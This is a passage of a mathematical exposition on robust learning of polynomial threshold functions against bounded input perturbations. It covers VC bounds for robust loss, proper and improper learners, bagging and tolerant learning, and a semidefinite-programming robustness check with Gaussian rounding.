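$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathrm{err}_{\rho,D}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\rho,S}(f)\big|\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta\ln m}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2m}}.$$

When ρ = δ/γ, the learner's empirical robust error at that radius is zero, so the right-hand side bounds its robust error on new data. The theorem follows once $m$ is large enough to make the right-hand side at most ε.

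Awasthi and colleagues choose a sample size of $m=c(\Delta+\log(1/\eta))/\varepsilon^2$ for a constant $c$. Because their lemma has a factor of $\ln m$, $m$ must be slightly larger, of order $(\Delta\log(\Delta/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\eta))/\varepsilon^2$, although there are sharper uniform bounds without that factor. The proof also allows a failure probability of η for both the randomised checks and the lemma, so each should get η/2 to keep the total at η.

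Quadratics in ten variables have 66 coefficients and VC dimension 66. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 0.1 at about 734,000 examples. The first term contributes 0.0986 of this, so greater confidence requires relatively few additional examples. Lowering η to one in a million raises $m$ only to about 760,000. Halving ε raises $m$ to about 3.3 million.

This calculation does not depend on the factor γ. Learners with γ = 1 and γ = 10 both need 734,000 examples to guarantee robust error of at most 0.1, but the guarantee holds at radius δ for γ = 1 and at radius δ/10 for γ = 10.

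The $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from estimating the error rates of all classifiers, good and bad. This learner only ever outputs a classifier with no failures on the sample, which is easier to vouch for. A fixed classifier with robust error above ε survives $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To cover a whole infinite class, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, adapt a classical argument that compares the sample with a second, imaginary one. The probability that any classifier with robust error above ε has a perfect record is at most

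$$2\Big(\frac{2em}{\Delta}\Big)^{\Delta}2^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

They use the error-region definition of robustness, but the argument carries over to given labels. In the ten-variable example, this probability drops below 0.05 at about 13,500 examples, fewer by a factor of 54. However, Δ here must be the VC dimension of the robust losses, and nothing so far shows that this is 66.

### The full radius

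A learned classifier that is robust at radius δ/γ can still have high robust error at radius δ. Take a distribution on the line with positive examples at +1 and negative ones at −1, and let δ = 0.9 and γ = 3. A threshold at 0 is robust at radius 0.9, so the data are robustly realisable. The learned classifier only has to be robust at radius δ/γ = 0.3, and a threshold at 0.6 achieves this, because the adversary can move the positive example only to 0.7. At radius 0.9, the adversary can move the positive example to 0.1, where it is misclassified, but still can't move the negative example past the threshold. The δ-robust error of this threshold therefore equals the probability of drawing +1, which could be 0.99.

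The quadratic classifier $\mathrm{sgn}((x-0.6)(x+1.5))$ does worse. It also has zero robust error at radius 0.3, but at radius 0.9 the adversary can also push −1 past −1.5, so its robust error is 1 whatever the weights of the two points. More data would not help, since both classifiers have zero robust error at radius 0.3 on the whole distribution, and the theorem allows the learner to return either.

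A separate test set can at least expose the problem. One can run a deterministic check at any radius ρ on fresh examples and count the rejections. By the check's guarantee, the expected rejection rate lies between the robust error at ρ and the robust error at γρ. With 150 fresh examples, the expected rate exceeds the observed one by more than 0.1 with probability below 5%. So few are enough because the classifier is fixed before it is tested. The 734,000 examples are needed for a guarantee in advance.

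### The VC dimension of the robust loss

Uniform bounds depend on the VC dimension of the classifiers' robust losses. This is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class produces every pattern of robust successes and failures. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) introduced a quantity of this kind, the adversarial VC dimension, in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. They proved that it equals the ordinary VC dimension for halfspaces when a norm limits the adversary, and that it can be larger or smaller for other classes and adversaries. Awasthi and colleagues cite the halfspace result and say that Lemma 3.3 follows because a PTF is a linear classifier in a higher-dimensional space.

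The dual-norm formula shows why the halfspace result is plausible. If we count the boundary as an error, a halfspace fails at $(x,y)$ exactly when

$$y\langle w,x\rangle+yc-\delta\|w\|_*\le0.$$

This inequality is linear in the $n+2$ numbers $(w,c,\|w\|_*)$, with coefficients $(yx,y,-\delta)$ that depend only on the example. The robust losses are therefore among the halfspaces through the origin in $n+2$ dimensions, so their VC dimension is at most $n+2$, one more than the exact value. This argument works because every perturbation set is the same ball, shifted, so the adversary can lower every example's score by the same amount, $\delta\|w\|_*$.

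In feature space, however, the perturbation sets have different shapes and sizes, so the theorem about a single ball does not cover them. For quadratics in one variable with features $(x^2,x)$ and a radius of 0.5, the perturbations of $x=0$ form an arc of width 0.25 in the first feature. The width is 2 at $x=1$ and 20 at $x=10$.

The shapes of the perturbation sets matter even for halfspaces and convex sets in the plane. Place $2^m$ points at equal distances around a circle and assign each a different subset of $\{1,\dots,m\}$. A line can cut off a small cap around any one of these points without touching the others, and we can make the caps disjoint. Take $m$ positive examples, and let the perturbation set of example $i$ be the convex hull of all the points whose subset contains $i$. With $m=3$ there are eight points, 45° apart, and each perturbation set is a quadrilateral.

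For each cap, there is a halfspace that labels the cap negative and everything else positive. If the subset at that cap contains $i$, the adversary can move example $i$ into the cap and cause an error. Otherwise every corner of example $i$'s perturbation set lies on the positive side, so their convex hull does too, and the adversary cannot cause an error. The $2^m$ halfspaces therefore produce every pattern of errors on the $m$ examples. Since $m$ is arbitrary, no bound on the VC dimension of the robust loss holds for all convex perturbation sets, even though halfspaces in the plane have an ordinary VC dimension of 3.

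The construction is contrived (for $m=10$ it uses 1,024 caps, each shallower than five millionths of the radius), and it does not refute Lemma 3.3. But it shows that linearity in feature space is not enough to prove the lemma. A proof must also use the fact that the perturbation sets come from a polynomial map.

### Eliminating the perturbation

Here is one way to do that. A PTF with coefficients $w$ fails at $(x,y)$ at radius ρ when

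$$\text{there exists } z\in\mathbb R^n:\quad y\,\langle w,\psi(x+z)\rangle\le0\ \text{ and }\ z_i^2\le\rho^2\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Quantifier elimination rewrites such a statement without "there exists". For example, $z^2+bz+c=0$ has a real solution exactly when $b^2-4c\ge0$, which does not involve $z$. Gourdeau and colleagues used this method for halfspaces and a Euclidean adversary. Renegar's 1992 bounds limit the number and degree of the polynomial inequalities that remain after elimination. A 1995 theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum then shows that a class has VC dimension at most $2k\log_2(8eps)$ if it has $k$ real parameters and $s$ polynomial inequalities of degree at most $p$ decide membership. This gives a bound of $O(n^3)$ for halfspaces, well above the linear bound that Cullina and colleagues obtain for given labels.

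The same derivation works for PTFs of degree $d$, though Awasthi and colleagues do not give it. There are $N$ parameters, $n$ variables to eliminate, and $n+1$ inequalities of degree at most $d+2$. The coefficients, the input and the label remain as free variables, about $N+n$ in all. Renegar's bounds leave at most $((n+1)(d+2))^{O(nN)}$ inequalities of degree at most $((n+1)(d+2))^{O(n)}$. The logarithm in the theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum turns these enormous numbers into

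$$\text{VC dimension of the robust loss}\ =\ O\big(nN^2\log(n+d)\big).$$

For fixed $d$, $N$ grows as $n^d$, so the bound is polynomial in $n$. Definition 3.2 requires only a polynomial number of examples, so Theorem 5.2 still holds with a larger sample.

For quadratics we can carry out the elimination by hand and get actual numbers. Each face of the cube fixes some coordinates of $z$ at ±ρ and leaves the others free, and there are $3^n$ faces, counting the cube itself. As in the bit-length argument, we can take a point with the lowest score on a face of the lowest possible dimension. There the free coordinates solve a linear system with a non-zero determinant, since otherwise we could slide along a direction of constant score to a smaller face. So the classifier fails at the example exactly when, for some face, three things hold:

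1. the determinant is not zero;
2. the solution of the linear system lies in the cube;
3. the score there, multiplied by $y$, is at most zero.

Cramer's rule writes the solution as a ratio of determinants. After we clear denominators, the conditions are polynomial inequalities in $w$, $x$ and $y$ of degree at most $2n+4$, with at most $n+2$ of them per face. The VC dimension of the robust loss is therefore at most

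$$2N\log_2\!\big(8e\,(2n+4)(n+2)\,3^n\big),$$

which grows as $Nn$, or $n^3$. In ten variables it is about 3,760, compared with the 66 that Lemma 3.3 assumes. With 3,760 in place of 66, the uniform bound needs about 54 million examples, and the faster realisable bound about 760,000. By coincidence, the proved figure is close to the one from the lemma as printed. The upper bound of 3,760 is crude, and the true dimension may be much nearer 66.

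*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) gives a more general condition. It splits robust failures into points that a classifier mislabels and points close enough to its boundary for the adversary to change the prediction. If both families of sets have finite VC dimension, a proper learner doesn't need much more data than in ordinary learning. For PTFs of fixed degree, the first family has VC dimension $N$, and elimination also bounds the VC dimension of the second.

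### When proper learners fail

Without such structure, even unlimited data may not be enough. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even when the data are robustly realisable and the adversary is limited to balls of a fixed radius.

The core of the construction resembles the caps of the circle and starts with $3m$ positive examples whose balls do not overlap. For every set $T$ of $m$ of them, the class contains a classifier that is wrong at one point in the ball around each member of $T$ and right everywhere else. Each classifier therefore fails robustly on exactly $m$ of the examples. No two classifiers share a wrong point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. If $T is chosen at random and the distribution is uniform over the other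 $2m$ examples, the classifier for $T$ is perfect. A learner that draws $m$ examples misses at least half of these $2m$ and cannot distinguish the ones it misses from the members of $T$, but it must return a classifier from the class, which fails on $m$ examples. Montasser and colleagues show that its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine such classes for all values of $m$ into a single class for which no sample size is enough.

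In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) prove that the same failure occurs, with the same constants, for halfspaces whose boundary passes within a fixed distance $W$ of the origin. They cut a sphere of radius slightly more than $W$ into pieces and build the perturbation sets from these pieces. Every allowed halfspace cuts off part of the sphere and so fails on some examples. The limit $W$ matters because a halfspace with a distant boundary could put the whole sphere on one side. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that such perturbation sets are unlikely to occur in practice. Still, a simple class does not prevent the failure by itself, and the guarantee for PTFs depends on both the class and the cubes.

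### A majority vote of robust classifiers

An improper learner can succeed on the example with $3m$ balls by taking the majority vote of any three of the classifiers. At most one of the three is wrong at any point, so the majority is right everywhere, even though each classifier on its own fails on a third of the examples.

In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) turns this idea into a learner for every class of finite VC dimension. Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a vote. The robust version repeats the following steps.

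1. Choose a number $t$ at random between $m/4$ and $m-1$.
2. Draw $t$ examples, with replacement, from the first $t$ training examples.
3. Run RERM on them and keep the resulting classifier.

The output is the majority vote. On robustly realisable data, its robust error is $O((\Delta+\log(1/\eta))/m)$ with probability at least 1 − η, where Δ is the ordinary VC dimension. The best previous bound for arbitrary perturbation sets was exponential in Δ.

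Voting removes the dependence on the robust loss because we can treat the best perturbation against a vote as if it were chosen before seeing any data. If we fix one perturbation for each possible input in advance, evaluating the class at the perturbed inputs gives a class of VC dimension at most Δ, and an RERM classifier makes no errors on its own perturbed sample. Ordinary learning theory then bounds the chance that it errs at the chosen perturbation of a new example. This argument doesn't apply when an adversary faces a single classifier, because the adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing that classifier. But to defeat a vote of classifiers trained on many samples, the adversary must find a perturbation that fools about half of the possible RERM classifiers. The best such perturbation depends on the distribution of these classifiers and not on any single sample, so the argument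 applies. Bootstrap samples replace the independent samples that this argument assumes.

The number of RERM runs is proportional to $\Delta^*+\log(1/\eta)$, where $\Delta^*$ is the dual VC dimension. This is the largest $k$ for which the class contains $k$ classifiers whose labels take all $2^k$ patterns as the input varies. It can be as large as $2^{\Delta+1}-1$, and Montasser proves that some classes need at least $\Delta^*$ runs however much data the learner has. For PTFs it is at most $N$, because the label of a fixed input is a linear threshold function of the coefficients. Quadratics in ten variables have $N=66$, so they need at most a constant times 66 runs, plus the confidence term.

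### The ellipsoid learner as the RERM step

Montasser's theorem assumes a deterministic procedure that performs exact RERM, but the exactness is not necessary here. With the adversary's radius set to δ/γ, the proof uses only that each classifier belongs to the class and has zero empirical robust error at this radius on its bootstrap sample. If the data are robustly realisable at δ, so is every bootstrap sample, and the approximate ellipsoid learner returns such a classifier for each one. The learner might fail on a sample that is separable at δ/γ but not at δ, but no such sample occurs under this assumption.

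The theorem Montasser relies on requires the classifier to be a function of the sample. The ellipsoid method and the check for linear classifiers are deterministic, but the check for general quadratics uses random numbers, so two runs on the same sample may return different classifiers. We can fix this by attaching an independent random string to each training example, as an extra input coordinate that every classifier ignores and no adversary can alter. Each run then takes all its random numbers from the string of the first example it draws. This makes the classifier a function of the extended sample and leaves both VC dimensions unchanged.

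A run can still fail because a randomised check wrongly accepts a candidate. The theorem covers an imaginary learner that replaces every failed run with an exact RERM with unlimited time. The real learner gives the same output unless some run fails. With $k$ runs, each with failure probability $\eta/k$, this possibility adds at most $\eta$ to the total failure probability.

So a vote of ellipsoid learners achieves robust error $O((\Delta+\log(1/\eta))/m)$ at radius δ/γ. It takes polynomial time whenever a single run of the learner does. The argument does not use the VC dimension of the robust loss, so the gap in Lemma 3.3 does not affect it. For quadratics, it lowers the proved bound on the sample size from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$.

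But tracking the constants through Montasser's proof gives a bound on robust error of about $32{,}000\,c\,\Delta/m$, where $c$ is an unspecified constant from earlier work. In the ten-variable example, this bound requires about $21c$ million examples, far more than the 760,000 for a single proper classifier unless $c$ is very small. The vote is also improper, since a majority of quadratic PTFs is generally not a quadratic PTF, so it does not meet Definition 3.2. For the same reason, the check for quadratics cannot test the vote directly. If the check certifies more than half of the voters at an example, the vote is robust there. However, the vote can also be robust where the check certifies half of them or fewer, as with the three voting classifiers above.

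### Tolerant learning

A tolerant learner at radius $r$ competes with the best classifier in the class at radius $(1+\alpha)r$, for some $\alpha>0$. On robustly realisable data, this is the guarantee of Awasthi and colleagues with $\delta=(1+\alpha)r$ and $\gamma=1+\alpha$, except that the tolerant learner may be improper and its running time is not limited.

In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) use the extra radius to smooth the classifier. Their learner runs RERM once at the larger radius, then gives each point the majority label that the resulting classifier assigns in a ball of radius $\alpha r$ around it. Taking the majority removes isolated wrong labels, like those that made proper learners fail.

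The analysis replaces each infinite perturbation set with a finite net of $k$ points, dense enough that a classifier correct on the net can be wrong on only a small part of the set. A small ball takes up a fraction $(\alpha/(1+\alpha))^n$ of the large one, so $k$ grows roughly as $(1+1/\alpha)^n$. But the VC dimension of the robust loss on $k$ perturbations is only about $\Delta\log k$, so the number of examples grows linearly with Δ and $n$ and only logarithmically with 1/α. Montasser's vote removes the dependence on $n$ and α but requires more RERM runs.

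Proper learning can still be impossible when there is a gap between the radii. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that for any limit on α, some class of VC dimension 1 has no proper tolerant learner at any α up to that limit, even with Euclidean balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues get a proper tolerant learner when every point lies in some ball on which the classifier's label is constant. Some quadratic PTFs violate this condition. For instance, $\mathrm{sgn}(-x_1^2)$ is positive only where $x_1=0$, a set that contains no ball. Comparing the learner with a robust benchmark also helps in the online version of the problem. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, bound the learner's excess mistakes in terms of the VC dimension, whereas the usual bound is infinite even for thresholds on a line.

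If the ellipsoid learner replaces RERM in the smoothing method, the radius shrinks by a factor of γ and again by a factor of 1+α. The learner's output is robust on the sample at radius δ/γ, and smoothing needs that radius to be $(1+\alpha)r$, so the final guarantee holds at $r=\delta/(\gamma(1+\alpha))$. With γ = 2 and α = 0.1, this is δ/2.2. More examples would allow a smaller α, but they cannot reduce γ.

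## An approximate check for quadratic classifiers

Awasthi and colleagues construct an optimiser for quadratic polynomials with γ of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ (Lemma 4.4) and use it to build a robustness check (Theorem 4.3). With probability at least 1 − η, the check either finds an error-causing perturbation of size at most $C\delta\sqrt{\log n}$, for some constant $C$, or certifies that none of size up to δ exists. They then use the check with the ellipsoid method to show that degree-2 PTFs are $O(\sqrt{\log n})$-approximately robustly learnable (Corollary 5.5).

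For a classifier $f(x)=x^\top Qx+q^\top x+s$ and a labelled example $(x,y)$, the polynomial to maximise is $-y\,f(x+z)$. Written out as a function of the perturbation, it is

$$g(z)=z^\top Az+b^\top z+c,\qquad A=-yQ,\quad b=-y(2Qx+q),\quad c=-y\,f(x).$$

A perturbation causes an error when $g(z)\ge0$.

### Semidefinite programming

A linear program maximises a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear inequalities. In a semidefinite program, the unknowns are the entries of a symmetric matrix $X$, which must also be positive semidefinite, so $v^\top Xv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. Each $v$ gives one linear inequality in the entries of $X$, so there are infinitely many constraints, as in robust learning. Here, however, an exact check is easy. If the smallest eigenvalue of $X$ is negative, a corresponding eigenvector $v$ gives a violated inequality. Otherwise, $X$ is positive semidefinite.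 The ellipsoid method can therefore solve semidefinite programs in polynomial time, to within any chosen additive error.

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products $X_{ij}=\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$ of some list of vectors. So we can treat the vectors as the unknowns, and the program is then called a vector program.

The hard part of maximising $g$ is the products $z_iz_j$. Awasthi and colleagues replace each number $z_i$ with a vector $u_i$ and each product with an inner product. A further unit vector $u_0$ stands for the number 1, so that the linear term $b_iz_i$ becomes $b_i\langle u_i,u_0\rangle$:

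$$\max\ \sum_{i,j=1}^nA_{ij}\langle u_i,u_j\rangle+\sum_{i=1}^nb_i\langle u_i,u_0\rangle+c\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u_i\|_2^2\le\delta^2,\ \ \|u_0\|_2^2=1.$$

The value of this program is at least the maximum of $g$ over the cube, because for any $z$ in the cube, the vectors $u_i=z_iu_0$ satisfy the constraints and give an objective value of $g(z)$. If the program's value is negative, then $g$ is negative on the whole cube, so the classifier is robust at the example.

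The matrix $X$ replaces the feature vector of $z$. Exact separation for the convex hull of the cube's feature vectors is intractable. However, the matrices allowed by the program form a larger convex set containing that hull, and separation for this set takes one eigenvalue computation.

If $A$ has no positive eigenvalues, using the larger set does not change the maximum. The components of the $u_i$ orthogonal to $u_0$ cannot raise the objective, so we can drop them and read off an optimal $z$. This applies to the circle classifier $x_1^2+x_2^2-4.5$ at the positive example $(1,2)$. At radius 0.05 the program's value is −0.205, which certifies robustness, and at radius 0.1 it is 0.08, the true maximum.

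The program can fail to certify a robust classifier. One such classifier is $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3+1.2$, with the origin as a positive example and δ = 1. The sum of products is linear in each coordinate, so its minimum over the cube is at a corner, where it is either 3 or −1. The lowest score is therefore 0.2, and the classifier is robust. But three unit vectors 120° apart in a plane orthogonal to $u_0$ are feasible for the program. Each pair has inner product −½, so the program's value is $1.5-1.2=0.3$. Because this value is positive, there is no certificate.

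### Gaussian rounding

When the program's value is not negative, the check must turn the vectors back into numbers. It first splits each vector into $u_i=t_iu_0+u_i^\perp$, where $t_i=\langle u_i,u_0\rangle$ and $u_i^\perp$ is orthogonal to $u_0$. The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a vector ζ whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians.
2. Set $\hat z_i=t_i+\langle u_i^\perp,\zeta\rangle$ for each $i$.
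3. Repeat with fresh draws, discard any $\hat z$ larger than γδ, and keep the remaining one with the highest $g(\hat z)$.

(The published version says only to pick the best draw. Without the size limit, that might be one that is too large.)

The average of $g(\hat z)$ over the draws is exactly the program's value. The inner products $\langle u_i^\perp,\zeta\rangle$ have mean zero, and the expected product of two of them is $\langle u_i^\perp,u_j^\perp\rangle$. So

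$$\mathbb E[\hat z_i]=t_i=\langle u_i,u_0\rangle,\qquad \mathbb E[\hat z_i\hat z_j]=t_it_j+\langle u_i^\perp,u_j^\perp\rangle=\langle u_i,u_j\rangle.$$

The second identity also holds for $i=j$, so it covers the squared terms. Substituting both identities into $g$ gives the program's objective term by term.

Keeping the direction of $u_0$ out of the randomness preserves the linear terms on average. With the simpler rule $\hat z_i=\langle u_i,\zeta\rangle$, the products would still have the right averages, but every $\hat z_i$ would have mean zero, so the linear terms would average to zero. For example, $g(z)=2z-z^2$ on $|z|\le1$ has its maximum of 1 at $z=1$. The program sets $u_1=u_0$, and the rule of Awasthi and colleagues returns $\hat z=1$ every time. The simpler rule returns a standard Gaussian, for which $g$ averages −1.

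Fixing $\hat z_0=1$ avoids dividing by a random number. The alternative is to round $u_0$ to $\hat z_0=\langle u_0,\zeta\rangle$ and divide all the other coordinates by it. This preserves the sign of $g$, but it makes the perturbation very large when $\hat z_0$ is close to zero.

In the example with three vectors, $t_i=0$ and only the two components of ζ in the plane matter. If these are $(1.5,0)$ and the first vector points along the first axis, the rounding gives $\hat z=(1.5,-0.75,-0.75)$. The products add up to −1.6875, so the score is −0.4875 and the check finds an error of size 1.5. The nearest error is at distance $\sqrt{1.2}\approx1.095$, so the classifier is robust at δ = 1, but the check rejects it. The guarantee permits this because the size of the error it found is between δ and γδ.

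### The largest coordinate

Each $\hat z_i$ is a Gaussian with mean $t_i$ and standard deviation $\|u_i^\perp\|_2$, and the program's constraint says that $t_i^2+\|u_i^\perp\|_2^2\le\delta^2$. Write $\hat z_i=t_i+\|u_i^\perp\|_2G_i$ with $G_i$ a standard Gaussian. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\hat z_i|\le\delta\sqrt{1+G_i^2}.$$

A coordinate can therefore exceed γδ only if $G_i^2>\gamma^2-1$, which has probability at most $e^{-(\gamma^2-1)/2}$. By the union bound, the probability that any of the $n$ coordinates exceeds γδ is at most $n\,e^{-(\gamma^2-1)/2}$. The logarithm arises because $\gamma^2$ must grow as $2\ln n$ to offset the factor of $n$.

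### Reaching the average

A draw must also satisfy $g(\hat z)\ge\max_{\|z\|_\infty\le\delta}g(z)$, and so far we know only that $g(\hat z)$ is at least that large on average. A random variable can fall below its average almost all the time if a few rare values are very large, but a low-degree polynomial of Gaussians cannot. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that a non-constant polynomial of degree $k$ in independent random signs exceeds its mean with probability at least $e^{-2k}/4$, however many variables it has.

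The proof starts from $Y=g-\mathbb E[g]$. Since $Y$ has mean zero, its positive part contributes exactly half of $\mathbb E|Y|$, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$\big(\tfrac12\mathbb E|Y|\big)^2\le\mathbb E[Y^2]\,\Pr[Y>0].$$

So $Y$ is positive reasonably often unless $\mathbb E|Y|$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{\mathbb E[Y^2]}$, as it would be for the lottery. O'Donnell shows that $\sqrt{\mathbb E[Y^2]}\le e^k\,\mathbb E|Y|$ when $Y$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, and the bound follows.

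Awasthi and colleagues cite a version of the theorem for finite probability spaces, which does not literally cover Gaussians. O'Donnell's book also explains how to bridge the gap: replace each Gaussian with a sum of $M$ random signs divided by $\sqrt M$, which leaves the degree unchanged, and let $M$ grow. For quadratics we get $p=e^{-4}/4\approx0.0046$, or one draw in 218. (If $g(\hat z)$ is constant, every draw equals the mean.)

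### An explicit factor

Suppose one draw reaches the mean with probability at least $p$. Choose γ so that the coordinate bound fails with probability at most $p/2$:

$$\gamma=\sqrt{1+2\ln\frac{2n}{p}}.$$

Then a single draw satisfies both requirements with probability at least $p/2$. With $p=e^{-4}/4$ the formula becomes $\gamma=\sqrt{9+2\ln(8n)}$, which is 5.15 for a 28-by-28 image ($n=784$) and only 6.1 for a 224-by-224 colour image ($n=150{,}528$).

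If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and some quadratic classifier is perfectly robust at radius 0.3, the learner's guarantee holds at radius $0.3/5.15\approx0.058$. On the usual scale of 255 grey levels, the radius falls from about 76 levels to 15.

$p$ has little effect on γ because it appears inside a logarithm. Even $p=1$ would give 3.96, so most of the loss comes from the number of coordinates. For Gaussian quadratics, we can improve the lower bound on $p$ somewhat. After a rotation, $Y$ is a sum of independent terms $\lambda_i(G_i^2-1)+\mu_iG_i$, and summing their fourth cumulants shows that $\mathbb E[Y^4]\le15\,\mathbb E[Y^2]^2$. By Hölder's inequality, $\mathbb E[Y^2]^3\le(\mathbb E|Y|)^2\,\mathbb E[Y^4]$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step now gives $p\ge1/60$. For 784 pixels, this lowers γ to 4.89 and raises the guaranteed radius to 0.061.

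It has more effect on the number of draws. For a 99% probability of success, the proof requires about 2,000 draws with the textbook value of $p$ and about 550 with 1/60. The draws take little compute compared with solving the program, which the check does only once per example. The three-vector example suggests that even 550 is more than necessary, because a draw in that example reaches the program's value with probability $e^{-1}\approx0.37$.

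### Certificates and solver error

The check can avoid wrong certificates altogether by certifying robustness only when the program's value is negative, rather than whenever the draws fail to find an error. When the value is zero or positive, an error of size at most γδ exists and each draw finds one with probability at least $p/2$. If every draw fails, the check gives no answer.

In practice a solver finds the program's value only to within an additive error ν. Suppose it returns vectors with value $v$ and guarantees that the optimum is at most $v+\nu$. If $v+\nu<0$, the certificate is valid. Otherwise $v\ge-\nu$, and rounding finds a point with $g(\hat z)\ge-\nu$. The signed score there is at most ν, so the classifier may still be correct at that point by a small margin.

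This does not affect the learner's iteration bound if ν < τ/2, where τ is the margin. The bound relies on a small ball of classifiers whose signed scores are at least τ/2 at all perturbed points, so a cut at a point where the candidate scores at most ν still keeps the whole ball. The solver's running time depends on ν only through log(1/ν).

A certificate can also take a form that anyone can verify without trusting the solver. It consists of numbers μ and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n\ge0$ such that

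$$g(z)\le\mu+\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_iz_i^2\quad\text{for all } z\in\mathbb R^n,\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mu+\delta^2\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i<0.$$

On the cube, $z_i^2\le\delta^2$, so the two inequalities together make $g$ negative there. We check the first inequality by testing whether the matrix of the quadratic $\mu+\sum_i\lambda_iz_i^2-g(z)$ is positive semidefinite. By semidefinite programming duality, the smallest possible value of $\mu+\delta^2\sum_i\lambda_i$ equals the value of the vector program, so suitable $\lambda_i$ and $\mu$ exist whenever that value is negative. In the three-variable example, $\lambda_i=\tfrac12$ and $\mu=-1.2$ work for every radius below $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.894$.

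### One program for the whole training set

We can also use the dual certificate to build the single semidefinite program from robust optimisation, which finds a robust classifier without repeated checks. The coefficients of $g$ are linear in those of the classifier, so the classifier's coefficients can be unknowns too. We give each training example its own μ and $\lambda_i$, require a valid certificate at radius δ/γ for each example, and solve for all the unknowns together. Multiplying all the unknowns by a positive number preserves validity, so we can replace "less than 0" with "at most −1".

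This program has a solution whenever some quadratic is robust on the sample at δ. If the vector program for that quadratic had a non-negative value at radius δ/γ for some example, rounding would have a positive chance of producing an error of size at most δ, but a quadratic that is robust at δ has no such error. Only the proof now uses random draws, and the learner is deterministic. The factor of about 17 from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's general bound was therefore larger than necessary.

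The program is still very large. With 784 pixels and 1,000 examples, it has about 1.1 million unknowns and 1,000 matrix constraints, each on a matrix with 785 rows. But its constraints are explicit, which interior-point methods require.

### Earlier algorithms for quadratic programs

The relaxation and the use of Gaussian vectors come from the combinatorial optimisation problem of maximising $x^\top Mx$ over vectors of ±1, where $M$ has a zero diagonal. Arora, Berger and colleagues, in *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs*, credit Nesterov and then Nemirovski and colleagues with the first algorithms to approximate the maximum to within a factor of $O(\log n)$, in the late 1990s. Charikar and Wirth (2004), in *Maximizing quadratic programs*, rediscovered the result while working on clustering.

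The best-known rounding method of the time did not work for this problem. Goemans and Williamson had used it for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Their method keeps only the sign of each $\langle u_i,\zeta\rangle$, which yields values of ±1 directly. As Arora and colleagues note, negative entries in $M$ cause trouble for it. Sheppard's formula, which O'Donnell proves, shows why. For unit vectors with inner product ρ, the product of the two signs averages

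$$1-\frac2\pi\arccos\rho.$$

Sign rounding shrinks inner products by different proportions, turning 0.5 into 0.333 and 0.9 into 0.713. If the objective contains ten terms of +0.5 and five of −0.9, the program's value is 0.5, but rounding to signs gives −0.23 on average. The unrounded Gaussian coordinates preserve every inner product exactly in expectation, but some of the coordinates are larger than 1.

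For the ±1 problem, dividing the rounded point by γ puts it back in the cube and keeps at least $1/\gamma^2$ of the program's value. The approximation factor is therefore $\gamma^2$, which is of order $\log n$. We can then move the coordinates to ±1 one at a time without lowering the objective. With γ = 4.89, this guarantees about 4% of the program's value, whereas the robustness check keeps all of it but allows a point 4.89 times as far out.

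*Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) derives a new convex relaxation bound for non-convex quadratic programs, without requiring the matrix to be positive semidefinite. It does not remove the logarithmic factor for the program used here, whose value can exceed the true maximum by a factor of order $\log n$.

### Euclidean perturbations

If the adversary has a Euclidean budget, the check for quadratics can be exact. It requires maximising a quadratic over a ball, a problem known as the trust-region subproblem, which is tractable even when the quadratic has many local maxima.

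To see why, pick a number λ ≥ 0 that is larger than every eigenvalue of $A$. The function $g(z)-\lambda\|z\|_2^2$ is then concave, and its maximum is at the solution of

$$2(\lambda I-A)z=b.$$

Suppose this $z$ has length exactly δ. For any other point $z'$ in the ball,

$$g(z')\le g(z)-\lambda\|z\|_2^2+\lambda\|z'\|_2^2\le g(z),$$

so $z$ is the best point of the ball. Raising λ shortens $z$, and we can find the right λ by bisection. The solution may remain too short however close λ gets to its lower limit. If the limit is 0, the maximum is inside the ball. Otherwise the limit is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, and adding a multiple of its eigenvector extends $z$ to length δ without leaving the set of maximisers.

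For the circle classifier at $(1,2)$ and δ = 0.1, this gives λ ≈ 21.4 and $z\approx(-0.045,-0.089)$, which points toward the circle. The score at the perturbed point is 0.063, so the classifier is robust at $(1,2)$ to Euclidean perturbations of size 0.1, although it is not robust to maximum-norm perturbations of the same size.

Several faster methods exist. *A Second-Order Cone Based Approach for Solving the Trust Region Subproblem* (2016) uses a simpler convex program than a semidefinite one, and *The Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* (2019) cites a linear-time algorithm. The learning theorem extends to other $\ell_p$ norms, so quadratic classifiers are robustly learnable with γ = 1 against a Euclidean adversary.

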